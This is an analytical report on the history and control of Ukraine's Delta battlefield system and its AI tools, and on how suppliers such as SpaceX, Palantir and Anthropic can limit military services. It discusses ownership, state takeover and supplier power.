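Accounts date the start of work on Delta to around 2016 but differ on who did it. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* credits the volunteers. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Forces to introduce Delta system which gives advantage over occupiers* (2023) credits the armed forces, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024) credits the defence ministry's innovation centre, which did not open until 2021. These versions mostly describe the same people.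 According to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*, some Aerorozvidka members joined the army and formed military unit A2724, where they developed the initial version. Scroll.media dates the unit to 2016, while dev.ua's *If I am not needed in the IT field with my background* says its members organised it in December 2015.

The developers were soldiers when they wrote the first version of the Delta map, so the army could give them orders. But it didn't make other units use the map. Honchar says that NATO paid for the work, hoping to move Ukraine towards the alliance's way of coordinating forces, and that for years the Ukrainian army mostly kept using paper maps and radios.

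### Disbanded, then revived

The army disbanded A2724 in 2020 amid a scandal, according to Current Time. A 2022 press article reposted on the forum Belegger.nl gives the year as 2019 and blames the defence minister of the time, while dev.ua gives 2021. The most likely year is 2020. Members registered Aerorozvidka as a non-governmental organisation (NGO) that July, and the reorganisation continued into 2021, which would explain dev.ua's date.

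The ministry revived the team in late 2021 as the Centre for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies, headed by Marat Utiushev, who had helped organise A2724. The website dev.ua dates the decision to "the end of 2022", but links it to news of a possible invasion, so the year must be 2021.

It is unclear who held the code and servers in between. The developers lost their posts when the unit was disbanded, but the software and their knowledge of it evidently survived. When Russian columns approached Kyiv in February 2022, Honchar was at a headquarters in the city, using Delta to combine military intelligence with tips from civilians who had seen tanks pass their houses. Aerorozvidka then set up a network of situational centres to process such information, according to Shephard Media's *Ukraine taps into its citizens for ISTAR information*. So for a time, an NGO and a ministry were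 both running parts of the same system.

### The transfer and the orders that followed

CSIS says Delta passed from Aerorozvidka to the ministry in 2023, but doesn't describe the terms. The transfer may have changed little for the programmers, many of whom already worked at the ministry's centre. On 4 February 2023 the Cabinet introduced Delta in the defence forces and allowed the ministry to host it in a cloud outside Ukraine, beyond the reach of Russian missiles, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Govt of Ukraine decides to introduce Delta system in Defense Forces*.

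Some sources treat this resolution as Delta's official adoption, while CSIS dates it to August 2024. That month, the headquarters of the Supreme Commander-in-Chief (the president) decided to deploy Delta to every unit in the defence and security sector, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Deploys Delta Situational Awareness System Across All Defense Units*. The sector includes the National Guard, the border guards and the police, so the resolution introduced Delta and the August 2024 decision extended its use.

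On 6 August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, ordered the armed forces to use Delta at all levels and called it the only source for all data exchange. Rozouvan cautioned in *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU*, for the defence publisher Janes, that it was unclear when Delta would be fully integrated or whether it would become the main command system. Soldiers could also keep using other maps they prefer, despite the order.

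The table sets out who held what at each stage. The gaps are largest before 2023.

| Period | Code | Servers | User accounts | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2016 to 2020 | Army unit A2724 | Unclear | Unclear | NATO, according to Honchar |
| 2020 to late 2021 | Probably the former members of the unit | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Late 2021 to early 2023 | The ministry's centre and Aerorozvidka | Unclear | Probably both | Unclear |
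| Since 2023 | The ministry's centre | A foreign cloud, with Cabinet permission | The ministry's centre | The state, with foreign support |

Aerorozvidka still builds technology for the army and trains soldiers. Aerorozvidka's *Experience is not internalized if no changes occur* describes a course that the group and the ministry's centre run together on information systems, including Delta.

### A fight over the programmers

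The dispute over Delta continued after the state took it over, because the ministry and the military command did not always agree. ITC.ua's *Ukrainian Armed Forces disband IT units* summarises an investigation by hromadske, a Ukrainian news outlet, into two army units that had recruited experienced people from IT companies at the start of the full-scale invasion. The units built intelligence and mapping systems linked to Delta, and more than 300 military units had connected to these systems.

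Soldiers from these units said that an order banning Delta went out almost immediately after the armed forces changed commander in early 2024. The ban ended after the defence minister and soldiers complained to Ukraine's partners abroad. Then the security service and other agencies inspected the developers. Before the inspections ended, an order transferred 150 people from one unit to a combat brigade, apparently at random. A man with five years in special operations was to become a diesel mechanic, and another without a driving licence was to drive an infantry fighting vehicle.

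The command called this a mistake, but the soldiers spent four months in limbo, two of them on 1,500 to 2,000 hryvnias (about $40 to $50). The command then decided to disband their unit and cut the other. The developers had to pause their projects, answer only critical requests and turn away new users. They also worried about what would happen if Russia captured colleagues who knew where the intelligence came from and how the system worked.

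The soldiers spoke anonymously and had an interest in saving their units. A member of parliament and InformNapalm, a volunteer intelligence group that knew some of the soldiers personally, confirmed the account, but the General Staff's explanation is missing. If the account is accurate, the army could stop a system without touching its code or servers. Donors were paying for the cloud hosting, and the ministry was willing to provide the infrastructure, but the armed forces would not let other organisations take over the specialists.

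The ministry could also remove Delta's managers. On 12 February 2025 it dismissed Utiushev (Volokita, 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Ministry dismisses Utiushev, head of key digital weapon development*). He had led the centre for three years and told Forbes Ukraine, which dev.ua quotes, that nobody had given him a reason. The magazine's unnamed sources speculated that he had disagreed with a newly appointed deputy minister.

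Delta survived his dismissal, probably because its chief architect, Artem Martynenko, stayed. Martynenko took over the centre temporarily and was still overseeing the software for the ministry in August 2026. Utiushev, who had known him for ten years, said nothing bad would happen to the centre while Martynenko was there. That confidence suggests the system depended heavily on one officer.

### What the ministry gained

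The ministry can now decide who sees what on Delta's map, and CSIS describes different permissions for each level of command. The centre also runs a protected app store and can remotely erase military data on a lost or captured phone that uses it. In late 2024 soldiers could still choose whether to install the store. They also kept some control over drone video, since anyone streaming it through Delta Tube, a Delta service, could decide who was allowed to watch.

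State ownership made hiring programmers and changing the rules more bureaucratic, according to CSIS, yet the centre added functions much faster than Aerorozvidka had on its own. The war must explain some of that speed, since it brought users and money at the same time as the state took over. Delta had more than 30 software releases in 2022, before the transfer that CSIS describes.

Some voluntary tools later became compulsory. The Delta team built Mission Control, a tool for planning drone flights, because Ukrainian crews were jamming each other and competing for frequencies. In 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, ordered every crew to enter its operational data there, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control*. This lets headquarters see data from crews that once planned their flights among themselves.

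The units, not the ministry, still have the authority to order strikes, but they increasingly choose targets from information that the ministry's software selects and displays. A change to the permissions or a faulty update could hide a friendly position from a crew without anyone giving an order.

On 24 November 2026 Ukraine and Germany signed a letter of intent that would let Germany use and adapt the Delta software and help develop new functions. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026) says this will not give Germany access to Ukraine's combat data. Germany plans to support Delta's development, in part through the IT Coalition, a group of countries that provides IT support to Ukraine's forces.

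### Where the AI comes in

The volunteers' original map contained no AI, and the main AI functions came later, through video. Vezha, a program for watching and analysing many drone feeds at once, began in the 411th Separate Battalion of the Territorial Defence Forces. The ministry's centre improved it and added it to Delta in 2024. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Kateryna Chernohorenko* says that Vezha ended dependence on outside services, while developers or the Russian authorities often blocked the video platforms that Russian troops used.

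Avengers, the ministry's object recognition system, searches the same video. Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* describes an operator watching 30 feeds. When Avengers detects a probable vehicle in one of them, an alert appears beside that feed. A person checks the image, decides what the object is and publishes it to a layer of Delta's map. The marker includes the coordinates, time, image, source and username of the person who reported it.

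That username could help an investigator find the person who mistook a civilian lorry for a military one. The investigator would also need to know which version of Avengers raised the alert and whether the reviewer had time to check it properly. In September 2024 the ministry said that Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. At that rate a reviewer may start approving alerts out of habit, though nobody has published figures on how often reviewers reject them.

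Méheut and Konovalova watched a similar process in a command post of the First Separate Assault Regiment. Software drew coloured frames on the screens to distinguish Russian equipment from Ukrainian, with orange for objects that were hard to tell apart. When the software flashed a red frame around a running Russian soldier, a duty officer entered his coordinates, and a marker appeared on the map for nearby units. Officers had three attack drones in the air within minutes.

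The ministry's AI centre has an assistant for commanders, SPECTR, which can already draw on Delta. In August 2026 the centre said that commanders would soon be able to test it when planning attacks. The ministry has also created a centre called A1 to develop AI for drones and battlefield analysis, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense has created the "A1" center*. The people who maintain Delta's map may therefore not be the people who train the models connected to it.

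One of those models comes from Talia Beech, a technical adviser at NATO's Allied Command Transformation, who first wrote it to study where endangered birds gather and how many there are. It now looks for patterns in the movements of Russian forces, without tracking individuals. The command's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) says that in June 2026 the model was still being integrated into Delta, which by then had more than 200,000 users. Less than two years earlier, Delta's developers had been aiming for 100,000.

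### Kropyva, which the state did not absorb

Kropyva is tablet software that gunners use to find targets on a map and work out how to aim. In a ministry survey cited by CSIS, Kropyva and Delta were among the three combat systems that soldiers used most. Kropyva's makers claim that 90% of Ukrainian artillerymen use it. It has no documented AI function, but it has a direct role in targeting.

Army SOS, a Ukrainian volunteer organisation, developed the mapping software Kropyva and appears still to be responsible for at least part of it. *An Approach to Improving the Digital Transformation Management System (DTMS)*, by Korendovych and Yasenko (2025) of Ukraine's National Defence University, calls Kropyva a community initiative and refers readers to Army SOS for the software. The paper dates the state's official introduction of Delta to February 2023 but mentions no equivalent decision for Kropyva.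 Kropyva seems to have entered the army because gunners installed it, and any formal approval came later or remains unpublished.

The state nevertheless supports Kropyva. The innovation centre that develops Delta also trains soldiers to use Kropyva, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Research on FPV application and training initiatives for DELTA and Kropyva*. The two systems exchange data, though CSIS says they are not fully integrated. So even without owning Kropyva, the ministry can influence how soldiers use it and what information it receives from Delta.

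Kropyva can exchange data with Delta without the internet, which suggests that an artillery battery could keep working for some time if Kropyva's makers or the ministry cut it off. Delta keeps all its data in a foreign cloud, so its users depend much more on whoever runs the servers. But a central system is easier to correct. To fix a fault in Kropyva's calculations, its makers would have to update thousands of tablets, some of which might be offline for days.

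Korendovych and Yasenko see both benefits and drawbacks in the variety of volunteer programs, which they call "patchwork automation". Competition produced useful tools quickly, and losing one didn't disable the others. But the programs often couldn't exchange data, so soldiers had to transfer it by hand, and several groups spent money solving the same problem. They propose common technical standards that would still let outside developers take part. They acknowledge that their model is untested, but Kropyva, a widely used program, already works with Delta while remaining outside the ministry.

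### The infected artillery app

A volunteer program can also do harm if an enemy alters it before it reaches the troops. Yaroslav Sherstiuk, a serving Ukrainian artillery officer, wrote an Android app to help crews aim the D-30, a Soviet-designed howitzer. He developed and distributed it outside the official system, much as civilian volunteers did. The app reportedly cut aiming time from minutes to less than 15 seconds.

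In December 2016 the American security company CrowdStrike said it had found a copy of the app containing X-Agent, a malicious program it associated with Fancy Bear, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. According to CrowdStrike, the hackers had spread this copy through Ukrainian military forums from late 2014. The program could read a phone's messages and contacts and get its approximate location. CrowdStrike suggested that Russia might have used this information to find the guns, and cited reports that Ukraine had lost more than 80% of its D-30s, compared with about half of its artillery overall.

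The 80% figure was wrong. It came from a pro-Russian blogger's reading of data from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute that publishes annual counts of military equipment. In March 2017 IISS told Voice of America that its data did not support the claim, because some of the apparent losses were guns the army had moved to other units. CrowdStrike then lowered its estimate to 15% to 20% of the pre-war stock, excluding guns lost when Russia captured a naval infantry battalion in Crimea.

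Even the lower figure doesn't show that Ukraine lost any guns because of the app. Armies lose artillery in war without any hacking, and Russia also had drones and radar to find Ukraine's guns. Ukraine's defence ministry denied that the losses had anything to do with the app. To connect the two, an investigator would need to know which crews had installed the infected copy and whether Russia hit them more often than similar crews without it.

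Sherstiuk had some technical control, since each user needed an activation code from him. But he couldn't stop someone from altering a copy of the app and posting it on a forum. The ministry's protected app store addresses this weakness by giving soldiers a trusted place to download programs. In late 2024 it offered 68 apps, 14 of them made specifically for military operations. The store also lets the ministry keep a volunteer's program off soldiers' phones.

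### Volunteers in other wars

Russia also depended on informal groups for drones, and its defence ministry then tried to bring them under control. *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* (Stepanenko, 2024), a study for the Washington-based Institute for the Study of War, describes a reorganisation that began in August 2024. The ministry wanted to centralise drone purchases and gain more control over operators and developers, some of whom had been fairly independent. Stepanenko thinks it probably also wanted to disband informal drone detachments to free soldiers for other duties. The study does not describe the groups' drones as using AI.

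One Russian case resembles the treatment of the Ukrainian programmers. In September 2024 two well-known drone operators, Dmitry Lysakovsky and Sergei Gritsai, died in an assault after their commander broke up their drone unit. In a video recorded beforehand, Lysakovsky accused the commander of sending them into the assault to get rid of them. The accusation is hard to verify, but the episode caused an outcry among Russian military bloggers.

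Russian software makers seem to have had less success getting an official map adopted. Current Time reports that pro-war bloggers blame military bureaucracy for Russia's lack of an equivalent to Delta, but they have their own quarrels with the defence ministry, so their explanation deserves some caution. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Méheut and Konovalova that Russia was developing an equivalent, though Ukraine was still ahead.

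After the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, volunteers from technology companies worked in Tel Aviv, using face recognition to look for missing people in photographs and videos of the attack. This documented use of AI was meant to find out who had died or been taken hostage, not to choose targets.

The New York Times reported in 2025 that employees of Google, Microsoft and Meta had joined an innovation hub in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, while on reserve duty. Soldiers and reservists there worked on face recognition, an Arabic-language AI model and software that compiled possible targets for air strikes. The report relied largely on officials who spoke anonymously, so the contribution of any one reservist is unknown.

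The reservists were under the Israeli army's command while they worked, so the army did not have to take these projects over. This makes their legal position much clearer than that of the Aerorozvidka volunteers before they joined the military. Their knowledge is harder to keep under military control, because a reservist who returns to a technology company takes her experience with her, and the army may need to call her up again when the software fails.

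In Myanmar, opponents of the military government that seized power in 2021 taught themselves to build drones from commercial parts, often with designs and advice from the internet. Resistance forces used these drones to drop explosives on soldiers. In April 2024 the National Unity Government, a rival administration formed by opponents of the coup, said it had sent nearly 30 drones against military targets in the capital, Naypyidaw. The military said it had stopped the attack. There is no documented use of AI for targeting in these drones.

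No recognised state backs the workshops. The National Unity Government claims authority over part of the resistance, while ethnic armed groups have their own commanders. A maker who falls out with one group might be able to supply another, and a group can try to take the drones by force. People harmed by a faulty drone would have great difficulty finding a court or ministry that could hold the maker or the commander responsible.

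### What the cases share, and the projects that disappeared

In Ukraine, Russia and Israel, armies controlled volunteer-built technology largely by controlling the people who made or used it. An army could stop a project by transferring those people, even when the makers held all the code. Enlistment can therefore give an army more power over software than a purchase contract does, but it also lets a commander who dislikes a project send its programmers to the trenches. Kropyva's makers have had more independence, and their software is still widely used.

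These histories can't show how often a volunteer project succeeds or what usually happens when a state takes one over. Delta is well documented because it became important enough for ministers, journalists and NATO to describe. Most other programs that volunteers built for the army are far less well known. A team had little reason to publish an account of its failure if it ran out of money or soldiers stopped using its app. The teams that survived also tell their own history, and ministries emphasise their own part in it.

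Even from Delta's history, we can't tell whether the state takeover made it successful. Its use was already spreading in 2022, when the army urgently needed a shared map because of the invasion. To judge the effect of takeovers, a researcher would need to follow a group of projects from the start, including those that failed. After the war, the ministry could make this possible by publishing which programs entered and left its app store and why.

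## Case histories of services that private companies can limit or switch off

The Ministry of Defence runs Delta, but soldiers often connect to the internet through Starlink, a satellite service controlled by the American company SpaceX. A brigade owns a drone once it arrives and can usually keep flying it if the maker goes bankrupt or changes its mind about supplying it, whereas a service works only while the supplier keeps its satellites, servers or licence available. The supplier can stop the service from another continent, and a crew may find out during a mission.

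SpaceX, the data company Palantir and the AI company Anthropic all began as startups and are now large. A company with many other customers can defy a defense ministry more easily than a small drone maker that depends on its orders.

### How a supplier keeps control

Many products are part weapon and part service, such as a drone whose guidance software needs regular updates. The table lists the main technical ways a supplier can keep control after delivery.

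| Means | What the supplier can do | What soldiers notice |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Block one user, one terminal or a whole unit | The login or connection fails |
| Geographic and speed limits | Cut the service inside an area or above a certain speed | A drone loses its link when it crosses the line or accelerates |
| Updates | Change how a product works, or stop improving it | Perhaps nothing until the enemy changes its equipment |
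| Encryption keys | Prevent anyone else from reading or altering the software | Their own technicians can't adapt it |
| Closed models | Change what an AI model recommends or refuses to do, without showing how it works | Perhaps nothing, because a deliberate change can look like an ordinary error |

A licence can also forbid certain uses, which doesn't prevent them by itself but gives the supplier legal grounds to use the other means of control. SpaceX has several of these means. Every Starlink user needs an account, and a network engineer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* said the company knows exactly where each terminal is.

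### Starlink near Crimea and Kherson in 2022

Days after the full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, to activate Starlink. Much of the country was losing its internet connection. Within months, more than 150,000 Ukrainians were using Starlink daily, according to Hathaway and colleagues. Soldiers used it to send pictures of possible targets to artillery commanders, who decided whether to fire. Ukrainian forces also began to control drones through it.

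Later in 2022, Ukraine sent naval drones packed with explosives towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, and they lost their connection. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk said that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast to stop the attack. Snopes (2023) traced how this story changed within days of publication. Musk replied that coverage there had never been active, and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol. Isaacson then accepted that the Ukrainians had only believed they had coverage, and he no longer claims that Musk cut it during the attack. But a Washington Post correction, quoted in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*, says Musk had disabled coverage within 100 kilometres of the coast before the attack began. It is therefore still unclear whether Musk switched the service off there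 before the attack or had never switched it on.

Musk told his followers that he refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). He also said that American sanctions barred service in Crimea without government approval, and that Starlink's terms of service prohibited offensive military use, according to Computing's *Musk 'switched off Starlink in Ukraine over nuclear fears'*. The argument about the terms of service is weak, since Ukrainian troops were already using Starlink in combat. Snopes asked the US Treasury about the sanctions but had received no reply when it published.

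Musk added that he would have switched the service on if President Biden had ordered him to, but he received no such order. By his own account, he made a decision about a naval attack because no government had done so.

A second case from 2022 became public in July 2025, when Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a real shutdown that September, during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the south. Three people familiar with the order said he told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. Employees deactivated at least 100 terminals, according to ARISE News' *Reuters: Musk Ordered Starlink Shutdown*. Surveillance drones lost their links, artillery units struggled to coordinate, and a Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. Musk reportedly feared that a Ukrainian success would provoke a Russian nuclear response,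 according to Zadorozhnyy's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*.

SpaceX called the report inaccurate but didn't identify any error, and Musk had written four months earlier that Starlink would never turn off its terminals. The sources are anonymous, but some knew of the order and others lost their connection near the front, which makes the shutdown fairly credible. Its effect on the battle is less certain, because encirclements fail for many reasons. Ukraine recaptured the area that November.

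### The terminal controls of 2026

Russian troops had also been using Starlink, with terminals they obtained despite sanctions. Khimich (2026), in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, says the troops began using it to guide drones on a large scale in December 2025. On 26 January a drone controlled through Starlink circled over Kyiv for several hours.

SpaceX first responded by cutting the connection of any terminal moving faster than a set speed, which was 75 km/h according to Tech Newsday's *Ukraine says Starlink curbs have slowed Russian drone attacks* and 90 km/h according to The Insider. SpaceX and Ukraine then introduced a whitelist. Ukraine compiles the list of approved terminals, and SpaceX blocks all others in the country. Civilians register their terminals at post offices or public service centres, while the army has a separate channel. Khimich dates the rules to 2 February,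 and DroneXL (2026) says the block took effect on 5 February. The ministry at first updated the list once a day, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян*, so a unit that had just replaced a damaged terminal might have had to wait until the next day.

The block on Starlink terminals seems to have hurt the Russian army quickly. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said Russian assaults had decreased along parts of the front, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). The source had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Institute for the Study of War also found that the block was already making it harder for Russia to attack Ukrainian supply routes.

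Ukraine and SpaceX shared technical control here, and each depended on the other. Ukraine couldn't disconnect Russian terminals by itself, and if the list was wrong, SpaceX could follow it perfectly and still connect Russian terminals. Khimich reports that a Russian agent had registered more than 1,000 terminals.

A restriction affected Ukraine's own forces overnight on 13–14 October, when terminals on fast-moving drones began losing their connections. The forces use Starshield, a military-grade service that the US government buys from SpaceX and that runs on Starlink's satellites. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) carried public accounts of the restriction from two well-known Ukrainian drone specialists, Serhii Beskrestnov and the fundraiser Serhii Sternenko.

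NV's *SpaceX restricts Starlink use on Ukrainian military drones, disrupting missions* (2026) describes a new speed limit of 100 miles per hour (160 km/h). In h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026), that figure is instead the speed up to which service returned on 15 October. Both accounts say the restriction disrupted missions, and h.ua mentions strike drones and the interceptors that Ukraine uses against incoming Russian drones. Some Ukrainian media reported a full recovery that day, but this was probably too optimistic. On 12 November, 105 members of the US Congress were still demanding the return of Ukraine's access, according to NV's *Ukraine caucus of 105 U.S. lawmakers presses Trump, SpaceX over Starshield disruptions* (2026).

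Nobody has publicly established who ordered the October restriction. Two American officials and one Western official told Reuters the order came from inside the White House and reached the leaders of the Defense Department, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official denied that President Trump had asked for it, and the White House spoke of a technical malfunction. Musk said the US government owned and controlled the Starshield systems, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026). Washington was reportedly pressing Kyiv at the time to stop striking Russian oil refineries, which suggests but doesn't prove a motive.

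Jim Himes, who is due to become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in January 2027, suspects that SpaceX may have acted alone. In a letter to Musk on 20 November, he wrote of a "potentially unilateral modification" of a government contract (Mollman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*). Ukraine's ambassador in Washington had received no explanation from either the Pentagon or SpaceX, according to an interview reported by Raufoglu in *Ukraine Still Awaiting US Answers On Starlink Restrictions As Lawmakers Demand Probe*. Ukrainian commanders had lost part of a weapon system and didn't know whether to complain to SpaceX or the US government.

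American approval also affects where Ukraine can use Starlink. President Zelenskyy said his defence ministry sought US permission, and more than $1 billion, to use it over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

### Palantir and the choice of targets

Palantir makes software that combines large amounts of data for armies, intelligence services and businesses. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, met Zelenskyy in Kyiv in June 2022 and offered to help. *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* (Bergengruen, 2024) reports that more than half a dozen Ukrainian agencies were using the company's products by early 2024. Some of the uses were unrelated to fighting, such as planning mine clearance or working out how to keep schools open.

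Palantir's MetaConstellation tool collects commercial satellite images and other data about an area for military users. The company's software combines them with drone footage, radar, reports from people on the ground and classified information, some of it from allies. AI models then suggest which enemy positions to attack and how. An officer can pass a position to commanders at the front or decide to strike it.

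Palantir has no command authority, but its software influences what an officer considers. The officer may never look at a target that the model ranks low. He could check a suggested target against the original drone video, but he would find it much harder to notice one that the software had left out.

Karp has said that Palantir is responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. That claim helps him sell software, and Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) note in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* that it has had little independent verification. It also fits poorly with how much targeting now goes through Delta and drone crews who find targets on their own screens. Palantir's role may be larger in long-range strikes. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has said that its systems help to analyse and plan attacks deep inside Russia, according to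 The Insider. There is no good evidence for a pro-war Russian Telegram channel's suggestion that PRISMA, the Ukrainian military intelligence platform for planning long-range drone routes, is built on Palantir's Gotham software.

Bergengruen reports that Ukraine paid nothing for Palantir's software, at least until early 2024, although partner countries had contributed tens of millions of dollars. A free service is attractive to a country at war, but it leaves Ukraine unable to pressure the company by withholding payment. Published accounts don't establish who owns the versions that engineers adapted for Ukraine, or how much notice Palantir must give before withdrawing them. Palantir also says that its models learn from each strike, and it is unclear who keeps what they have learned.

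Ukraine could continue without Palantir more easily if its own staff understood the software. In 2023, fewer than a dozen local Palantir employees adapted it and worked directly with officials, some perhaps closely enough to raise the question of direct participation in hostilities. If Palantir ordered them to stop, the ministry would need people who could do the same work, and might have to hire some of those employees.

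There is no public report of Palantir cutting off or restricting Ukraine's access. The company's interests have matched Ukraine's so far, because the war demonstrates its products. Rita Konaev, a Georgetown University researcher, asked Bergengruen what would happen when companies' interests no longer matched those of governments, a situation Ukraine has not faced with Palantir.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

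Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense concerned limits on future use, not a cut-off during an operation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of general-purpose AI models, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows it to keep a supplier's products out of military systems.

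On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

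The two courts could both be right, because a government can have a real security concern and still unlawfully punish a company for its speech. The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That reasoning could apply to many suppliers, because every company that updates a model after delivery has some ability to influence it, including a Ukrainian startup that sends a new guidance module to the front.

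A government might answer that it has more reason to expect interference from a company that has already said which military uses it opposes than from one that has never objected. But a company that states its limits before signing also gives the army a chance to choose another supplier, and commanders can plan around a limit written into a contract much more easily than one imposed without warning. SpaceX's customers learned of the October restriction when their drones lost contact.

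A supplier's power to refuse support for autonomous weapons could also protect civilians, because it adds a check on how an army uses them, especially when the law is unsettled. Critics can fairly object that voters never chose the company's managers. That objection applies equally to Musk's decision about Crimea, whatever one thinks of the result.

### A drone that needs no server

Perennial Autonomy, Eric Schmidt's drone startup, has a very rich backer but is much smaller than these companies. Its Hornet attack drone costs $10,000 to $11,000, according to The Insider. The Hornet carries its own recognition software, and if it loses satellite navigation, it can find its position by comparing the ground below with stored images. It can lock on to a target from 300 to 500 metres away and dive at it without a communications link.

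The Hornet as described doesn't need a connection to Perennial Autonomy, so the company probably can't stop one that a brigade already has, unless it has hidden an expiry date or a remote lock in the software. It has two slower ways to limit the brigade, which are refusing to sell more drones and no longer updating the recognition software. Refusing sales would still matter quickly, because each attack destroys the drone. On updates, CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that AI trained on older pictures may not recognise a tank that now carries a cage or improvised armour. A brigade with old software could still fly its Hornets, but they would find fewer of the right targets and might pick out more wrong ones.

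Ukraine could replace Perennial Autonomy more easily than it could replace SpaceX. Many Ukrainian firms make AI-enabled drones, and some would take over at least part of Perennial Autonomy's orders. But if a small startup ran out of money or lost its two best programmers, its updates would stop just as they would if it deliberately refused to provide them.

### Do these companies now hold sovereign power?

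In an article published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Bienvenue and colleagues argue that private companies at least partly control the military AI they supply. Armies used to define a problem and invite companies to solve it, they write, but now companies such as Palantir develop a product first and then explain to the army what kind of war it should prepare for. These companies also keep control of the data systems after the sale, so they remain part of how the army makes decisions. A company whose share price depends on looking successful in war may want different things from the state it serves. Bienvenue and colleagues call the result a "redistribution of sovereign authority" from states to companies.

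Bienvenue and colleagues acknowledge that older arms makers also had shareholders, but they consider the new companies different because the army can't separate the product from its maker. If Reuters is right, the Kherson shutdown supports their view. An aircraft manufacturer can refuse to send spare parts, but it has rarely been able to ground a fleet within minutes during a battle.

States have several possible replies. They can switch supplier, compel the company to cooperate, buy the code or build their own system.

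Switching suppliers works best where several companies sell similar services. The Pentagon can replace Claude with another company's AI model, although soldiers would have to learn the new model's weaknesses and engineers would have to connect it to existing systems. Ukraine has no replacement for Starlink that operates on a similar scale. It could keep other radio and satellite links for its most important headquarters, but not for every drone.

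A government's power to compel a company depends on where the company is. Ukraine can put pressure on a Ukrainian startup through contracts, permits and exemptions from mobilisation. It can't give orders to SpaceX, but the United States can. Musk said he would have followed a presidential order over Crimea. If the Reuters account of October is correct, SpaceX carried out an order from the White House, and the United States held the power that Ukraine had lost.

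Ukraine lost some control over its own drones by depending on SpaceX, but that control may have gone to the US government rather than to the company. This possibility is the main weakness in the argument that companies are gaining sovereignty. When a country buys from abroad, the supplier's home government can matter more than the supplier's chief executive.

The United States has more ways to respond, but they are slow. Himes could ask Congress to block money for SpaceX until it meets certain conditions. He told the director of national intelligence that his committee couldn't fund "government systems that the government will not fully control". By late November Congress had not blocked any money, and Mollman says it was unclear whether Himes had the votes. Even a successful threat would take effect months after a crew had lost its drone. A company can limit or switch off a service in seconds,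 which gives it power even over a government that could eventually punish it.

Buying the code would help most with small software firms. A contract could require a startup to deposit its code, keys and build instructions with a third party, which would release them to the ministry if the firm collapsed or stopped updates. In April 2026 Ukraine's government adopted a policy on intellectual property in defence, covering technology that public bodies create or buy. Asters says contracts should state who owns a technology and who may use it, including after a state contract ends. But code is of limited use without people who understand it, and Starlink's code would be useless without the satellites.

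Building a system takes the longest and gives the most control. Bienvenue and colleagues cite Delta as the way Ukraine has kept some of its sovereignty. But Delta runs in a foreign cloud, and a soldier in a trench may need Starlink to open it, so Ukraine could lose access to its own system because it doesn't own the connection.

On balance, the Carnegie argument holds for Starlink but is weaker for software that a state could replace within months. Ukraine most needs a backup for services that would stop immediately and enough notice from suppliers to prepare for losing the others, but it doesn't need to own everything.

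### The data that Ukraine keeps

Ukraine has a huge collection of labelled footage from a modern war, which these companies can't easily get elsewhere. In the first months after the invasion, officials accepted almost any help that foreign companies offered. By late 2023 they had become more selective. A senior Palantir executive told Bergengruen that the message from Kyiv now seemed to be "you're lucky to be here".

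On 12 March 2026 the Cabinet formalised this advantage in Resolution No. 310. The procedure lets approved companies use the ministry's software to train, adjust and test AI models on military data, but not to copy or extract the data.

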